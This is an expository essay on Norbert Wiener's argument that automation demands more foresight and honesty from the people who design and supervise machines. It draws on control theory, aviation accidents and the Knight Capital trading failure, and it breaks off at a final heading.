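# Norbert Wiener's argument that automatic control asks more, not less, of the people who steer it

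## Feedback, control loops and the human operator

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. He argued that automatic machines would require more thought from the people who steer them, not less. Engineers and psychologists who later studied cockpits and process plants reached a similar view from their own evidence, and the question has come up again with AI systems that do long tasks under human supervision.

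In this literature, an operator is the person who runs, supervises or steers a machine or process, such as a helmsman, a pilot or someone at a refinery's control panel. Whether automation makes that person's job harder depends a good deal on their position relative to the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting that keeps a machine on course.

### The steering engine

Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, explained the feedback loop with a ship's steering engine. A big rudder is too heavy for a helmsman to move by hand, so a steam engine moves it. A linkage compares the position of the wheel with that of the tiller, the lever that turns the rudder, and opens the steam valves according to the gap between them. As steam drives the tiller, the gap shrinks and the valves close, and the motion stops when the tiller matches the wheel. If friction holds the tiller back, the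 gap stays open, more steam comes in and the engine pushes harder, so the helmsman doesn't have to know how much friction there is.

In feedback, the difference between the wanted and the actual result corrects the next action. Wiener thought that people work in much the same way. Someone who picks up a pencil does not consciously contract each muscle, and could not name the muscles without training in anatomy. The nervous system keeps reducing the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up, guided by the eye and, more often, by the sense of where the limbs are. If disease destroys that sense and the patient has no substitute for it, the patient cannot pick up the pencil.

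Control engineers call the steering engine a closed loop, because the result comes back to affect the action. An open loop has no return path. Central heating on a timer is open, since the boiler runs from six to eight whether the morning is mild or freezing. Adding a thermostat closes the loop. Open loops are cheap to build and work well as long as nothing unexpected happens. A closed loop can correct for disturbances nobody foresaw, but it can also start overcorrecting its own errors.

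How badly the mechanism overshoots depends on gain and delay. Gain is the strength of the correction for a given gap, which in the steering engine means how far the valves open for each degree. Delay is the time that passes before a correction shows up in the measurement. If the valves respond late, they are still set for an earlier gap when the tiller reaches the right angle, so steam keeps coming in and the tiller runs past. The engine then has to correct a gap on the other side. With a low gain, it pushes back gently, overshoots by less than before, and settles. With a high gain, it pushes back hard, late again, and the swings grow until the mechanism goes into a wild oscillation, which engineers call hunting, and breaks down.

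Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wondered whether people could also go into oscillation. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth if he knew of patients who reach for a pencil, overshoot, and then swing back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth said that doctors knew the condition well as purpose tremor, and often found it in patients with an injury to the cerebellum.

One way to stop hunting is to turn the gain down, which makes control sluggish. Another is to base each correction on where things will be when it arrives, rather than on the error a moment ago. The second method needs a forecast, and forecasting had brought Wiener and Bigelow together.

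### The gunner as part of the machine

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War faced an extreme form of delay. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, reports that a shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach its target. A gunner who fired at the aircraft's present position would miss. The simplest remedy was to predict its future position by extending its course in a straight line. Wiener saw a lot to recommend this, since a pilot who weaves spends longer in danger, but the pilot will probably weave anyway once the first shell has burst.

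Predicting an aircraft's path was worth attempting because the pilot's choices are limited. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious and might break up the aircraft. The control surfaces take time to act, and they change the aircraft's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only then its position. A frightened pilot is also likely to fall back on trained habits. The recent past of a flight path therefore holds some information about its next few seconds, and Wiener and Bigelow set out to extract it by machine.

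In their first designs, an apparatus precise enough to follow a smooth curve closely was so sensitive that small irregularities set it oscillating, and the oscillations died away slowly. The best predictor depended on the statistics of the flight paths it would meet. Given those statistics, the two men could work out the design with the smallest mean square error, which is the average of the squared misses.

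This system had a person at each end, the gunner and the enemy pilot. Some fire-control equipment took its aim directly from radar, but more often a human gun-pointer followed the target as an essential part of the machinery. Wiener held that designers had to know this person's characteristics to include them in the mathematics. In Galison's description, there was a lag between the gunner's decision to turn the gun and the command, and another between the command and the gun's movement. Analysts combined these lags with the shell's flight time and asked only how soon after the order the shell would reach its aim point. They treated both the gunner and the pilot as servomechanisms, devices that correct themselves by feedback.

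The predictor achieved little as a weapon. Galison says that Wiener never got it to predict more than a couple of seconds ahead, though the officials who saw it found even that uncanny. Wiener himself said that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight, but that the principles proved sound and were used to smooth data.

The idea of the operator as a component outlived the device. It suited its purpose but was narrow. A description of the gun-pointer's lags and typical errors covers his effect on whether the shell hits the aircraft, but not whether the aircraft is hostile, whether the battery should be firing at all, or who answers for a mistake. Those decisions were mostly somebody else's, but they matter more for an operator whose machine does the tracking by itself.

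Wiener's circle named its field "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947, from *kybernetes*, the Greek word for steersman. "Governor" comes from the same word by way of Latin. The group chose the name to acknowledge the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's early paper on governors (the devices that hold an engine's speed steady), published in 1868, and the steering engines of ships.

### From working inside the loop to supervising it

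The gun-pointer worked inside the loop, and without him the gun stopped following the target. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and applied psychologist at MIT, spent much of his career studying what happened to operators after that. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the research of 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modeled the entire closed loop with the operator inside it, and then turned to computers that help the operator decide or that carry out the decision. Wiener and Bigelow's idea of the gun-pointer belongs with the second phase, although it appeared during the first.

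The third phase produced supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it and steps in when necessary, instead of acting on the process directly. This is useful in undersea work, for example, because sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. A person who steers a vehicle three kilometres away over an acoustic link waits some four seconds to learn the effect of any movement. That delay makes overshoot likely, as in the steering engine. It is better for a computer on the vehicle to run a fast loop and for the person at the surface to run a slower one.

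An operator might use a robot arm on the sea floor to take a nut off a bolt. Under direct control, the operator moves the arm through every turn. Under supervisory control, the operator writes a routine in which the arm grips the nut, turns it, pulls, and measures the force. If the nut still resists, the arm turns it again; if it comes free, the arm returns control to the operator. The operator no longer has to make each movement, but has to decide beforehand how much force means the nut is still on the bolt, which someone using a spanner never has to do.

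In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Only intervening looks much like the old job. He expected skills of eye and hand to become less important and cognitive work more so.

Few operators switch entirely from manual control to supervision. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that in some process plants, normal running and shut-down are automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are manual. The same person therefore supervises most of the time but has to control the plant by hand when conditions are at their worst.

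### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, presents a ten-level scale of automation, from full human control to full computer control. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, gives a nine-level version. The table illustrates the nine-level version with an everyday decision, when to start the heating on a cold morning.

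| Level | What the computer does | The heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The resident looks at the thermometer and starts the boiler |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | An app lists possible start times |
| 3 | Ranks them | The app sorts the times by cost |
| 4 | Recommends one | The app proposes 5.30 |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The boiler starts at 5.30 if the resident taps "yes" |
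| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The boiler starts at 5.30 unless the resident taps "no" |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports | The boiler starts and the resident gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The boiler starts and the app keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts and ignores the person | The boiler starts, and the resident has no say in it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is significant because a sleeping resident, who would have kept the boiler from starting at level 5, has in effect agreed to it at level 6. In 2014 Sheridan placed the decision aids then appearing at air traffic controllers' workstations between levels 2 and 5, well below the level at which aircraft autopilots had operated for years.

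Critics complained that the scale did not tell designers which level to choose. Sheridan wrote in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that it was never meant to. He and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

A single number also doesn't show which part of a task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. For the heating, the stages are measuring the temperature indoors and out, working out how long the house will take to warm up, choosing the start time, and firing the boiler. One household might automate the first two stages and leave the choice to a person. Another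 might have no thermometer but a boiler that lights itself at the press of a button. The degree of automation across all four stages could be about equal in the two homes, but the residents would need to know and do quite different things.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment on a dynamic control task, suggests that it matters which parts of the work are automated. When the machine selected among the options, operators had a lower workload and a better grasp of what was going on, although performance improved only slightly. When the machine had been carrying out the task and then failed, operators recovered less well. Having people and machine draw up the options together worked less well than leaving this to either alone.

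The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale on other grounds. Because it runs from human control at one end to automation at the other, it implies that more of one means less of the other. He puts the two on separate axes and wants designers to aim high on both. A good thermostat achieves this, since it does nearly all the work and the resident can overrule it at any moment. The original scale still makes sense for a single decision, because at level 6 either the resident objects in time or the boiler starts. Shneiderman's two axes seem to describe a whole system better.

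### Three senses of "demand"

None of these scales measures how demanding the operator's job is, partly because "demanding" can refer to several things. Required competence is what a person must know and be able to judge to do the job well. Workload is the mental effort the person spends at a given moment. Responsibility is having to answer for the outcome.

An autopilot can reduce a pilot's workload without reducing the competence or responsibility the job requires. In cruise, the autopilot holds height and heading, so the pilot has less to do. The competence required may well rise, because as long as the airline expects the pilot to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnects, the pilot has to keep that skill and also learn what each mode controls and what makes the autopilot switch between modes. The captain is still responsible for the flight.

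A lack of this second kind of knowledge was central to the crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. According to the accident report, which Sheridan quotes, the pilot flying wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that began a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That put the autothrottle, which manages engine power, into a "hold" mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed. The aircraft lost height and then speed. The crew tried to abandon the landing at 100 feet but failed, and the main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the sea wall.

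The report attributed the accident to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan also asks designers whether there are too many modes for a busy crew to track. One accident can't show whether automation makes flying harder on balance, but this crew needed to know something that pilots with a plain throttle would never have had to learn. Workload was also among the causes, so an approach can be demanding even after a quiet cruise.

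Automatic control can also reduce the skill people need. Few people with a thermostat could keep a coal fire burning overnight, and they do not need to.

Automation may give air traffic controllers more responsibility. Sheridan describes pressure to move them from continuously watching and directing aircraft to a wider role, in which they coordinate flight plans and traffic flow while automation monitors for possible collisions. Each aircraft would then take less moment-to-moment effort. But when an alert came, the controller would have to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide what to do, and reach the aircraft by radio. Sheridan doubts that controllers will always have time to do this.

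Sheridan also worries about who is responsible when things go wrong. If hardware breaks, investigators can usually detect it and blame the equipment or its makers. More often the cause is less clear and may involve odd weather, software that wasn't designed for quite those conditions, or an operator who slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. Sheridan wants developers to adopt clear guidelines on who holds authority and who holds responsibility. People also need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes far longer than the designers expected, so an off switch is not as easy an answer as it looks.

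## What Wiener wrote between 1948 and 1964

In 1948, Wiener predicted that most people would soon have no thinking to offer that an employer would pay for. He did not fully state the seemingly opposite claim, that automation would require more thought from people, until his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

### Devalued labour

In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, Wiener compared two industrial revolutions. The first devalued the human arm. No pick-and-shovel labourer in the United States could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second, which computers and automatic control were about to bring, would devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first revolution, and Wiener thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second, but that people of average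 ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone wanted to buy.

Wiener's warning in 1948 was about wages. He argued that machines have most of the economic properties of slaves, so anyone who competes with them has to accept a slave's terms. He didn't know whether relief from menial work would be good for humanity, but he thought nobody should judge it by the money it saved. He wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling, which he thought would take a good deal of planning and struggle. He took his warning to officials of the CIO, an American federation of trade unions, who heard him sympathetically. But they agreed with him that union leaders, who knew about wage disputes and shop stewardship, were quite unprepared for the larger technical and economic questions. So Wiener already thought that some people faced harder problems because of automation, though he didn't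 turn this into a general argument.

In a 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, Wiener warned of "large scale industrial unemployment" (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). The same year, The New York Times invited him to summarise his views. His essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), remained unpublished in MIT's archives until Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, came across it in 2012.

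In May 1950 Wiener gave a talk before an MIT drama society's performance of *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot". *Robot Makes Free* (Nemenyi, 2023) quotes from the script. Wiener told the audience that the aircraft factory of the future would need two dozen assembly-line robots and one human being, a "taping expert", to tell the machines what to do. He called programming "taping" because the instructions came on tape. He also said that machines "demand to be understood", and that they would otherwise take the bread from workers' mouths. The talk contains both parts of his later position, that a factory would need almost no workers and that the one person left in it would have to think. A few days later he returned to the first part, declaring that American labour would soon be so superfluous that the state would have to take over whole industries.

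### Programming as a job done once

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained cybernetics to general readers. In the revised edition of 1954, he described an automatic car factory. A central computer takes readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and gauges, and drives motors, valves and tools. It also does much of the bookkeeping, filing and statistical quality control. Wiener noted that quality control had already become so standardised that a clerk who didn't understand its logic could do the calculations. He wrote that machines would affect white-collar as well as manual labour, and would take over every job that consists of low-level judgements.

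Programming such a machine takes a highly skilled specialist. But Wiener called it largely or entirely a one-time job, only part of which would need repeating when the factory changed over to something new. The cost, spread over an enormous output, would hardly matter. He expected corner grocers and garages to escape automation, partly because the machines were expensive and partly because such varied work would need a new program for almost every job. In 1954 he saw the effort of programming as a limit on how far automation would spread, and did not yet think that this effort would grow as automation spread.

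His remarks about dangerous plants are even further from the later claim. Wiener argued that an emergency in an oil refinery or a plant that handles atomic materials can do so much damage that people should think through the possibilities beforehand, rather than rely on "the excited judgment of somebody on the spot". If engineers can settle a policy in advance, they can put it on the tape, and the plant will follow it whenever the instruments give certain readings. He compared this with a railway signal tower, where interlocked switches stop a signalman from setting two trains on the same track. The operator has less to decide in an emergency because somebody else has made the decisions earlier and more calmly. Wiener did not address whether that person has to think harder than the operator would have.

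### What changed between the editions

The physicist and historian Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the 1954 text, compared the two editions. In 1950 Wiener presented the book as a protest against the inhuman use of human beings, especially in organisations where all orders come from above and nothing goes back up. In 1954 he built it around a more philosophical theme, the effect of statistical physics on modern thought. Heims missed the bluntness of the first version. He suspected that a publisher in the McCarthy years would have preferred a book that said less about capitalists misusing technology. He also thought that Wiener, busy with a lecture tour of India and several other projects, took little interest in the revision.

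In one addition about automation, Wiener wrote in 1954 that he had attended two large meetings with business managers since the first edition, and that many of the managers were alert to the social dangers. He was no longer so "thoroughly pessimistic". But in the same chapter he still predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

The other difference concerns his distinction between know-how, the ability to accomplish a purpose, and know-what, the ability to decide what the purposes should be. Wiener's example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player-piano but was interested only in its mechanism, not the music. He thought this a fine attitude in a high-school student. On the last page of the 1950 edition, he used the distinction to criticize Cold War politics, complaining that America's leaders had copied their opponents' ruthless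 methods and acted without a guiding principle.

The 1954 edition omits most of that political ending and places the distinction in a discussion of machines that make decisions. Wiener wrote there that the modern American will accept the machine's superior dexterity without asking much about the motives and principles behind its decisions. He added that people who hand their decisions to a machine, a government bureau or a corporation will not get the right answers unless they ask the right questions.

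A faster machine does not reduce people's need for know-what, the ability to decide what their purposes should be. But so far Wiener had only complained that Americans had too little of it. To support his later claim, he still had to explain why more automation should require more of it.

### Two steps towards the claim, 1959 and 1960

The first reason Wiener gave was that automation would "greatly increase" the responsibility of planners and organisers, because they would be able to do things they would never have thought of doing before. He said this in a 1959 interview in the magazine *Challenge*, which the philosopher Terrell Bynum quotes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. Having more responsibility is different from needing more skill. A factory owner who can suddenly replace a thousand workers has a heavy new responsibility, but may be no better equipped for it than before.

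Wiener's second reason concerned how well people understand their machines. He gave it in a lecture to American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, which the journal *Science* published the next year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. He argued that programming leaves both designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. People may eventually be able to work out any machine they have built, but the machine may do damage before they do.

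This supplied a main premise of the 1964 argument. It also brought back the operator, whereas the 1954 factory had hardly anyone besides the specialist who wrote the tape. Wiener ended by urging scientists to use the full strength of their imagination to examine where their new powers might lead. He still did not compare the thinking people would need to do with and without the machines.

By then Wiener had also changed his mind about how hard programming was. In his 1961 preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he reported that researchers at MIT had found the programming of a rigid machine "a very difficult task" and urgently needed devices to help with it. He saw learning machines as the way to get those devices, and gave them one of the edition's two new chapters. If he was right, machines might do part of the extra thinking that automation requires.

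### "Palpably false"

*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures at Yale and a seminar near Paris, both in 1962. In it Wiener describes a type of engineer or manager he calls the gadget worshiper. This person admires machines for their speed and accuracy and is impatient with people because they are undependable and unpredictable. He chooses meek subordinates, who work hard but are of little use once he no longer directs them. He is delighted to learn that machines can do some of their work, because machines never talk back. Wiener also suspects that the gadget worshiper wants something to blame. Wiener knew the type best from American business but said that it existed under communism too.

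Wiener goes on to say that gadget-minded people often expect a highly automated world to demand less human ingenuity and to relieve them of difficult thinking, as a Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome might have relieved his master. He calls this "palpably false". He had made the same comparison in the *Science* article, where he remarked that the clever slave must often have dominated the master instead of obeying him.

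Wiener's reason is that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek its owners' goals unless they design it to. They have to foresee every step of the process when they design it, whereas someone who does the job directly can look ahead a certain distance, start, and deal with new difficulties as they come up. Wiener expected the penalties for errors of foresight to increase enormously. He did not think fail-safe devices were sufficient, because an engineer has to recognise that a pump might explode before arranging for it to break down by emptying itself instead.

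A few pages later, Wiener concludes that the new machines may help people, but that this help makes "supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". He expects the future to be an ever harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not a hammock where we can lie while robot slaves wait on us.

Wiener's discussion of war games helps to explain the word "honesty". Nobody had experience of a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so planners who wrote the rules for such a game had to guess at the destruction. Those who guessed low could pass for patriots, and their guesses would let generals keep their purpose and missile companies keep their market. A planner could be intelligent enough to foresee a consequence and still have good reasons to leave it out. Wiener described the failure more simply in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, when U.S. News & World Report asked him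 about the danger from computers. He answered that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

### The argument in steps

Bynum complains that Wiener's discussions are often casual and incomplete where a reader wants rigour. The complaint is fair, and Wiener never set this argument out in order. The rough reconstruction below draws on *God and Golem* and the *Science* article.

1. A goal-seeking machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, which may differ from the goal they had in mind.
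2. People who do a job directly can start with limited foresight, compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and change course.
3. Automation can take away this chance, because people cannot inspect the work until it is finished or cannot understand it soon enough to step in.
4. Whoever sets up such a machine must therefore get the goal right and foresee, before it starts, the difficulties that people would otherwise have met along the way.
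5. Doing this beforehand is harder than correcting mistakes along the way.
6. Weak technology used to limit the harm that badly chosen goals could do, and more powerful machines remove that protection.
7. Circumstances change, so people have to do this work again and again.

*Conclusion:* automation demands more intelligence and honesty from the people who design and direct machines.

Premise 7 departs most clearly from what Wiener wrote in 1954, when he expected a specialist to program a factory more or less once. In *God and Golem*, where he discusses machines that help translators, doctors and inventors, he says people must keep adapting the machines to new conditions, because people in any one era have limited wisdom.

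The argument is weakest where people can still intervene. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over. A passenger with a handle and enough time to use it regains some of the trial and error ruled out in premise 3. So the conclusion holds best for machines that are fast, hard to understand, or impossible to stop halfway.

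Wiener also overstated how much designers must foresee. In his own example of a steering engine, feedback corrects for friction that nobody has measured. The designer needs to know what the rudder is for and roughly what conditions it will meet, but not every step the engine will take. Premise 4 therefore requires only foresight about goals and the range of possible disturbances. Even this can be hard, as Wiener knew from his work on the anti-aircraft predictor.

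Wiener's conclusion also depends on how thinking is counted. Suppose two programmers work for a year on a system that spares fifty clerks their routine decisions for ten years. The programmers' work may be harder than anything the clerks did, but two person-years of thought have replaced five hundred. Even if the programmers have to start again every year, the total is only twenty. Wiener's remark about spreading the cost of programming over a huge output implies a saving of this sort. His conclusion is plausible for the hardest thinking a society has to do, but it doesn't follow that people in general will think more, although his image of the hammock suggests they will.

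### Which people have to think harder

The forecast of devalued labour and the claim about harder thinking can both be true, because they mainly concern different people. Routine judgement loses market value, while those who choose goals and design systems face harder decisions. Wiener kept the first view when he reached the second, writing in the preface to *God and Golem*, dated August 1963, that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". The two views can look contradictory to readers who know the 1948 passage from Bynum, whose quotation stops at "devalue the human brain" and leaves out the words about routine decisions.

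Some tension remains, because in 1964 Wiener wrote about demands on "us". A bookkeeper who has lost her job to a computer does not face harder problems at work, though she may face them as a voter if her country has to decide what the machines are for. Wiener did direct his complaint about know-what at modern Americans generally. But in 1954 he also allowed that ending repetitive work might be good and might give people leisure. He could promise people relief from drudgery and still expect them to think, provided they had some say in how society used the machines.

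Commentators have mostly stressed the effects on workers. Heims tells readers to ask who benefits from a machine, and points to later research on how automation deskilled machinists. Another commentator, writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015), emphasises Wiener's fear that owners would use intelligent machines to eliminate or demean jobs on a massive scale. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls the late Wiener a prophet of displacement, but says he spoke just as eloquently about how automation could make poor countries rich. The reviewer also faults Heims's biography for setting Wiener against the mathematician John von Neumann as good against evil. Bynum, who regards Wiener as the founder of information ethics, pays more attention to the duties of planners.

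Nemenyi goes too far in arguing that Wiener's concern was never with autonomous machines that enslave people, and always with people who use other people as machines. The 1954 book gives this argument good support. In it, Wiener says the danger of a governing machine is that a few people will use it to control the rest, not that it might take control by itself. But in 1948 he called the dominance of machines, which the novelist Samuel Butler had imagined, an immediate problem, and in the *Science* article he wrote that it was coming nearer as machines improved.

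Nemenyi also identifies the gadget worshiper with the human cog, the obedient employee who avoids responsibility. This reading has some basis, since Wiener does mention people who hide behind their superiors. But his gadget worshiper is the one who picks the obedient employees and then looks forward to replacing them. On Wiener's account, it is chiefly the person giving the orders who wrongly expects to be able to stop thinking.

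## What a controller needs: timely information and enough responses

In his 1960 *Science* article, Wiener explained why people often can't stop a machine and think again. If they always could, his argument about automatic control would be much weaker.

### Why an off switch is not enough

People may come to understand a machine only after it has finished its task, and Wiener thought the delay could last years or even generations. This can happen if the machine is quicker than its owners, as machines already were within a limited range, even if it is no cleverer. People can still criticise what it does, but the criticism may come long after it matters. Wiener gave the example of a driver whose car may hit a wall before the driver can react to the danger and brake.

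A better brake would not have satisfied Wiener, because human action works by feedback, and people who lack information about how things stand have no reason to use the brake.

He explained this with two disorders of movement. A paralysed patient cannot move the muscles, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand up, having lost the sense of the body's position. Wiener thought ataxia could be as great a loss as paralysis. People are in the position of the ataxic patient when a machine works through its data faster than they can follow. They can turn it off, but may not know when to until it is too late.

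Wiener presented his next two examples together, but they involve different problems. The sorcerer's apprentice, who has enchanted a broom to carry water for him, knows that he is about to drown. He lacks the spell to stop the broom, and might drown before he could find it in his master's books. The owner of an automatic bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, could stop the line on any morning. But he may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A controller needs both an effective response and the information to use it in time.

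Speed is relative in the bottle factory example. Six months is not fast, but the owner gets into trouble because news of poor sales arrives slowly compared with the rate at which bottles pile up. Wiener said such problems arise whenever two operators on very different time scales control something together, whichever is faster. His example of a slow process was science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life. Scientists who want to know whether their work serves human ends can get only a partial answer within a career.

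### How much delay a controller can tolerate

A simple equation makes the effect of delay precise. Let x be the gap between the actual and the wanted state of a process, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane. Suppose the operator can change this gap at any chosen rate u, so that x'(t) = u(t), where x' is the rate at which x changes. The operator pushes back in proportion to the gap, but works from information that is T seconds old:

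u(t) = −K x(t − T)

K is the gain. If K is 2 per second, the operator responds to a gap of one metre by closing it at two metres a second. Putting the two equations together gives

x'(t) = −K x(t − T)

The kind of motion that follows depends only on the product KT. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the possibilities for a gain of 1, and Ohira and Ohira (2022), in *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations*, give the same thresholds for any gain:

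- If KT is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the gap shrinks to zero without overshoot.
- If KT is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the process overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die away.
- If KT equals π/2, the swings continue at a constant size, and each full swing takes four times the delay.
- If KT is greater than π/2, the swings grow without limit.

At the upper threshold, the gap swings steadily, changing fastest as it passes through zero, a quarter of a cycle after it was at its widest. An operator whose correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late pushes hardest at that moment, which keeps the swing going. With a weaker push the swing dies away, and with a stronger one it grows. For the lower threshold, suppose the gap shrinks smoothly as e^(−mt), where m is the rate of decay. Substituting this into the equation gives K = m e^(−mT). The right-hand side reaches its maximum,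 1/(eT), when m = 1/T, so smooth decay is impossible if KT exceeds 1/e.

The table compares a delay of 0.3 seconds, typical of someone steering by hand, with one of ten seconds, which represents a supervisor who has to understand what a machine is doing before correcting it.

| | Delay of 0.3 seconds | Delay of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at which swings stop dying away | 5.2 per second | 0.16 per second |
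| Highest gain without overshoot | 1.2 per second | 0.037 per second |
| Time to remove 95% of a sudden error without overshoot | 1.6 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Fastest regular disturbance that this correction reduces | One cycle in 4.3 seconds | One cycle in 2.4 minutes |
| Growing error that no gain can hold | Doubles in 0.2 seconds or less | Doubles in 7 seconds or less |

The first two rows come from the thresholds, and the next two follow from the same equation at the highest gain that avoids overshoot. The last row adds a term for an error that grows in proportion to its own size, which gives x'(t) = a x(t) − K x(t − T). No value of K makes this process stable if aT is 1 or more.

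The person steering by hand can correct for a gust of wind in under two seconds, but can't do anything useful about a vibration of several cycles a second. The supervisor can manage the level of a large tank or the temperature of a building, which drift over many minutes, but can't keep a car in its lane, because at motorway speed the car travels 300 metres before the first correction. Stronger corrections would make the supervisor's control worse, since correcting as strongly as the person at the wheel would give a KT of about 12, nearly eight times the limit for stability.

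These limits apply to an operator who keeps correcting in proportion to old readings, but people have other options. They can make one correction and wait to see its full effect before making another, which is slow but safe if the process doesn't go out of control in the meantime. They can act on a forecast, as Wiener and Bigelow tried to do for the anti-aircraft gunner. They can also stop the process. A stop button cannot cause overshoot, because the operator presses it only once, but harm accumulates until it is pressed.

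The equation also describes real people fairly well at the fast end of the range. In the 1960s the American control engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied people trying to keep a moving marker on target, much as a pilot holds an aircraft's attitude. They found that the person and the vehicle together approximately follow the equation over the frequencies that matter most for stability. This is called the crossover model of the human operator, after the crossover frequency, above which the loop responds too weakly to follow the target closely. In the equation, K is that frequency in radians per second, and T is the operator's effective delay, usually a few tenths of a second. Skilled operators tend to work between the two thresholds and accept a little overshoot in return for speed. When the target moves too quickly to follow, they lower their gain.

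In the crossover model, the combined behaviour of person and vehicle stays roughly the same from one vehicle to another, so the person has to supply whatever the vehicle lacks. If the controls set the marker's speed, the operator can push in proportion to the gap between the marker and its target. If they set its acceleration, the operator also has to respond to where the marker is heading, which takes longer and which pilots find harder. An automatic stabiliser that lets a pilot control an aircraft's speed of response instead of its acceleration therefore makes the pilot's task easier, contrary to what Wiener's general claim would suggest.

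McRuer's model covers people who steer continuously, but not supervisors who have been doing something else and may need many seconds after a failure just to find out what the machine was doing.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of them.

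Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to various trading venues. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares already traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and this code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no second person check the installation.

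When trading began, the flag activated Power Peg on that server. Without the counter that had provided its feedback, Power Peg ran as an open loop and kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. The failure resembles Wiener's ataxia, except that the feedback broke inside the machine.

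In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. The loss averaged about $170,000 for each second of the fault. The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, which it passed in less than a second if the positions built up at an even pace.

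Senior staff noticed at the market's opening that large positions were building up. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know the limits already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. Because the account held trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the positions were coming from. The technology staff searched for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, though it would have helped if the new code had been at fault.

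Nobody could have examined 1,500 trades a second, but speed explains only part of the failure. Forty-five minutes was plenty of time to disconnect a router, and the SEC found that the staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. From about 8.01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system also sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned them in time, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

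An automatic cut-off would have worked as fast as the router. Knight already had one for some strategies in a single trading group, but not for the whole firm. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires brokers to control these risks. Deciding where to set a cut-off still takes human judgement, but people can make that decision in advance, when they have time to think.

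### Enough responses to match the disturbances

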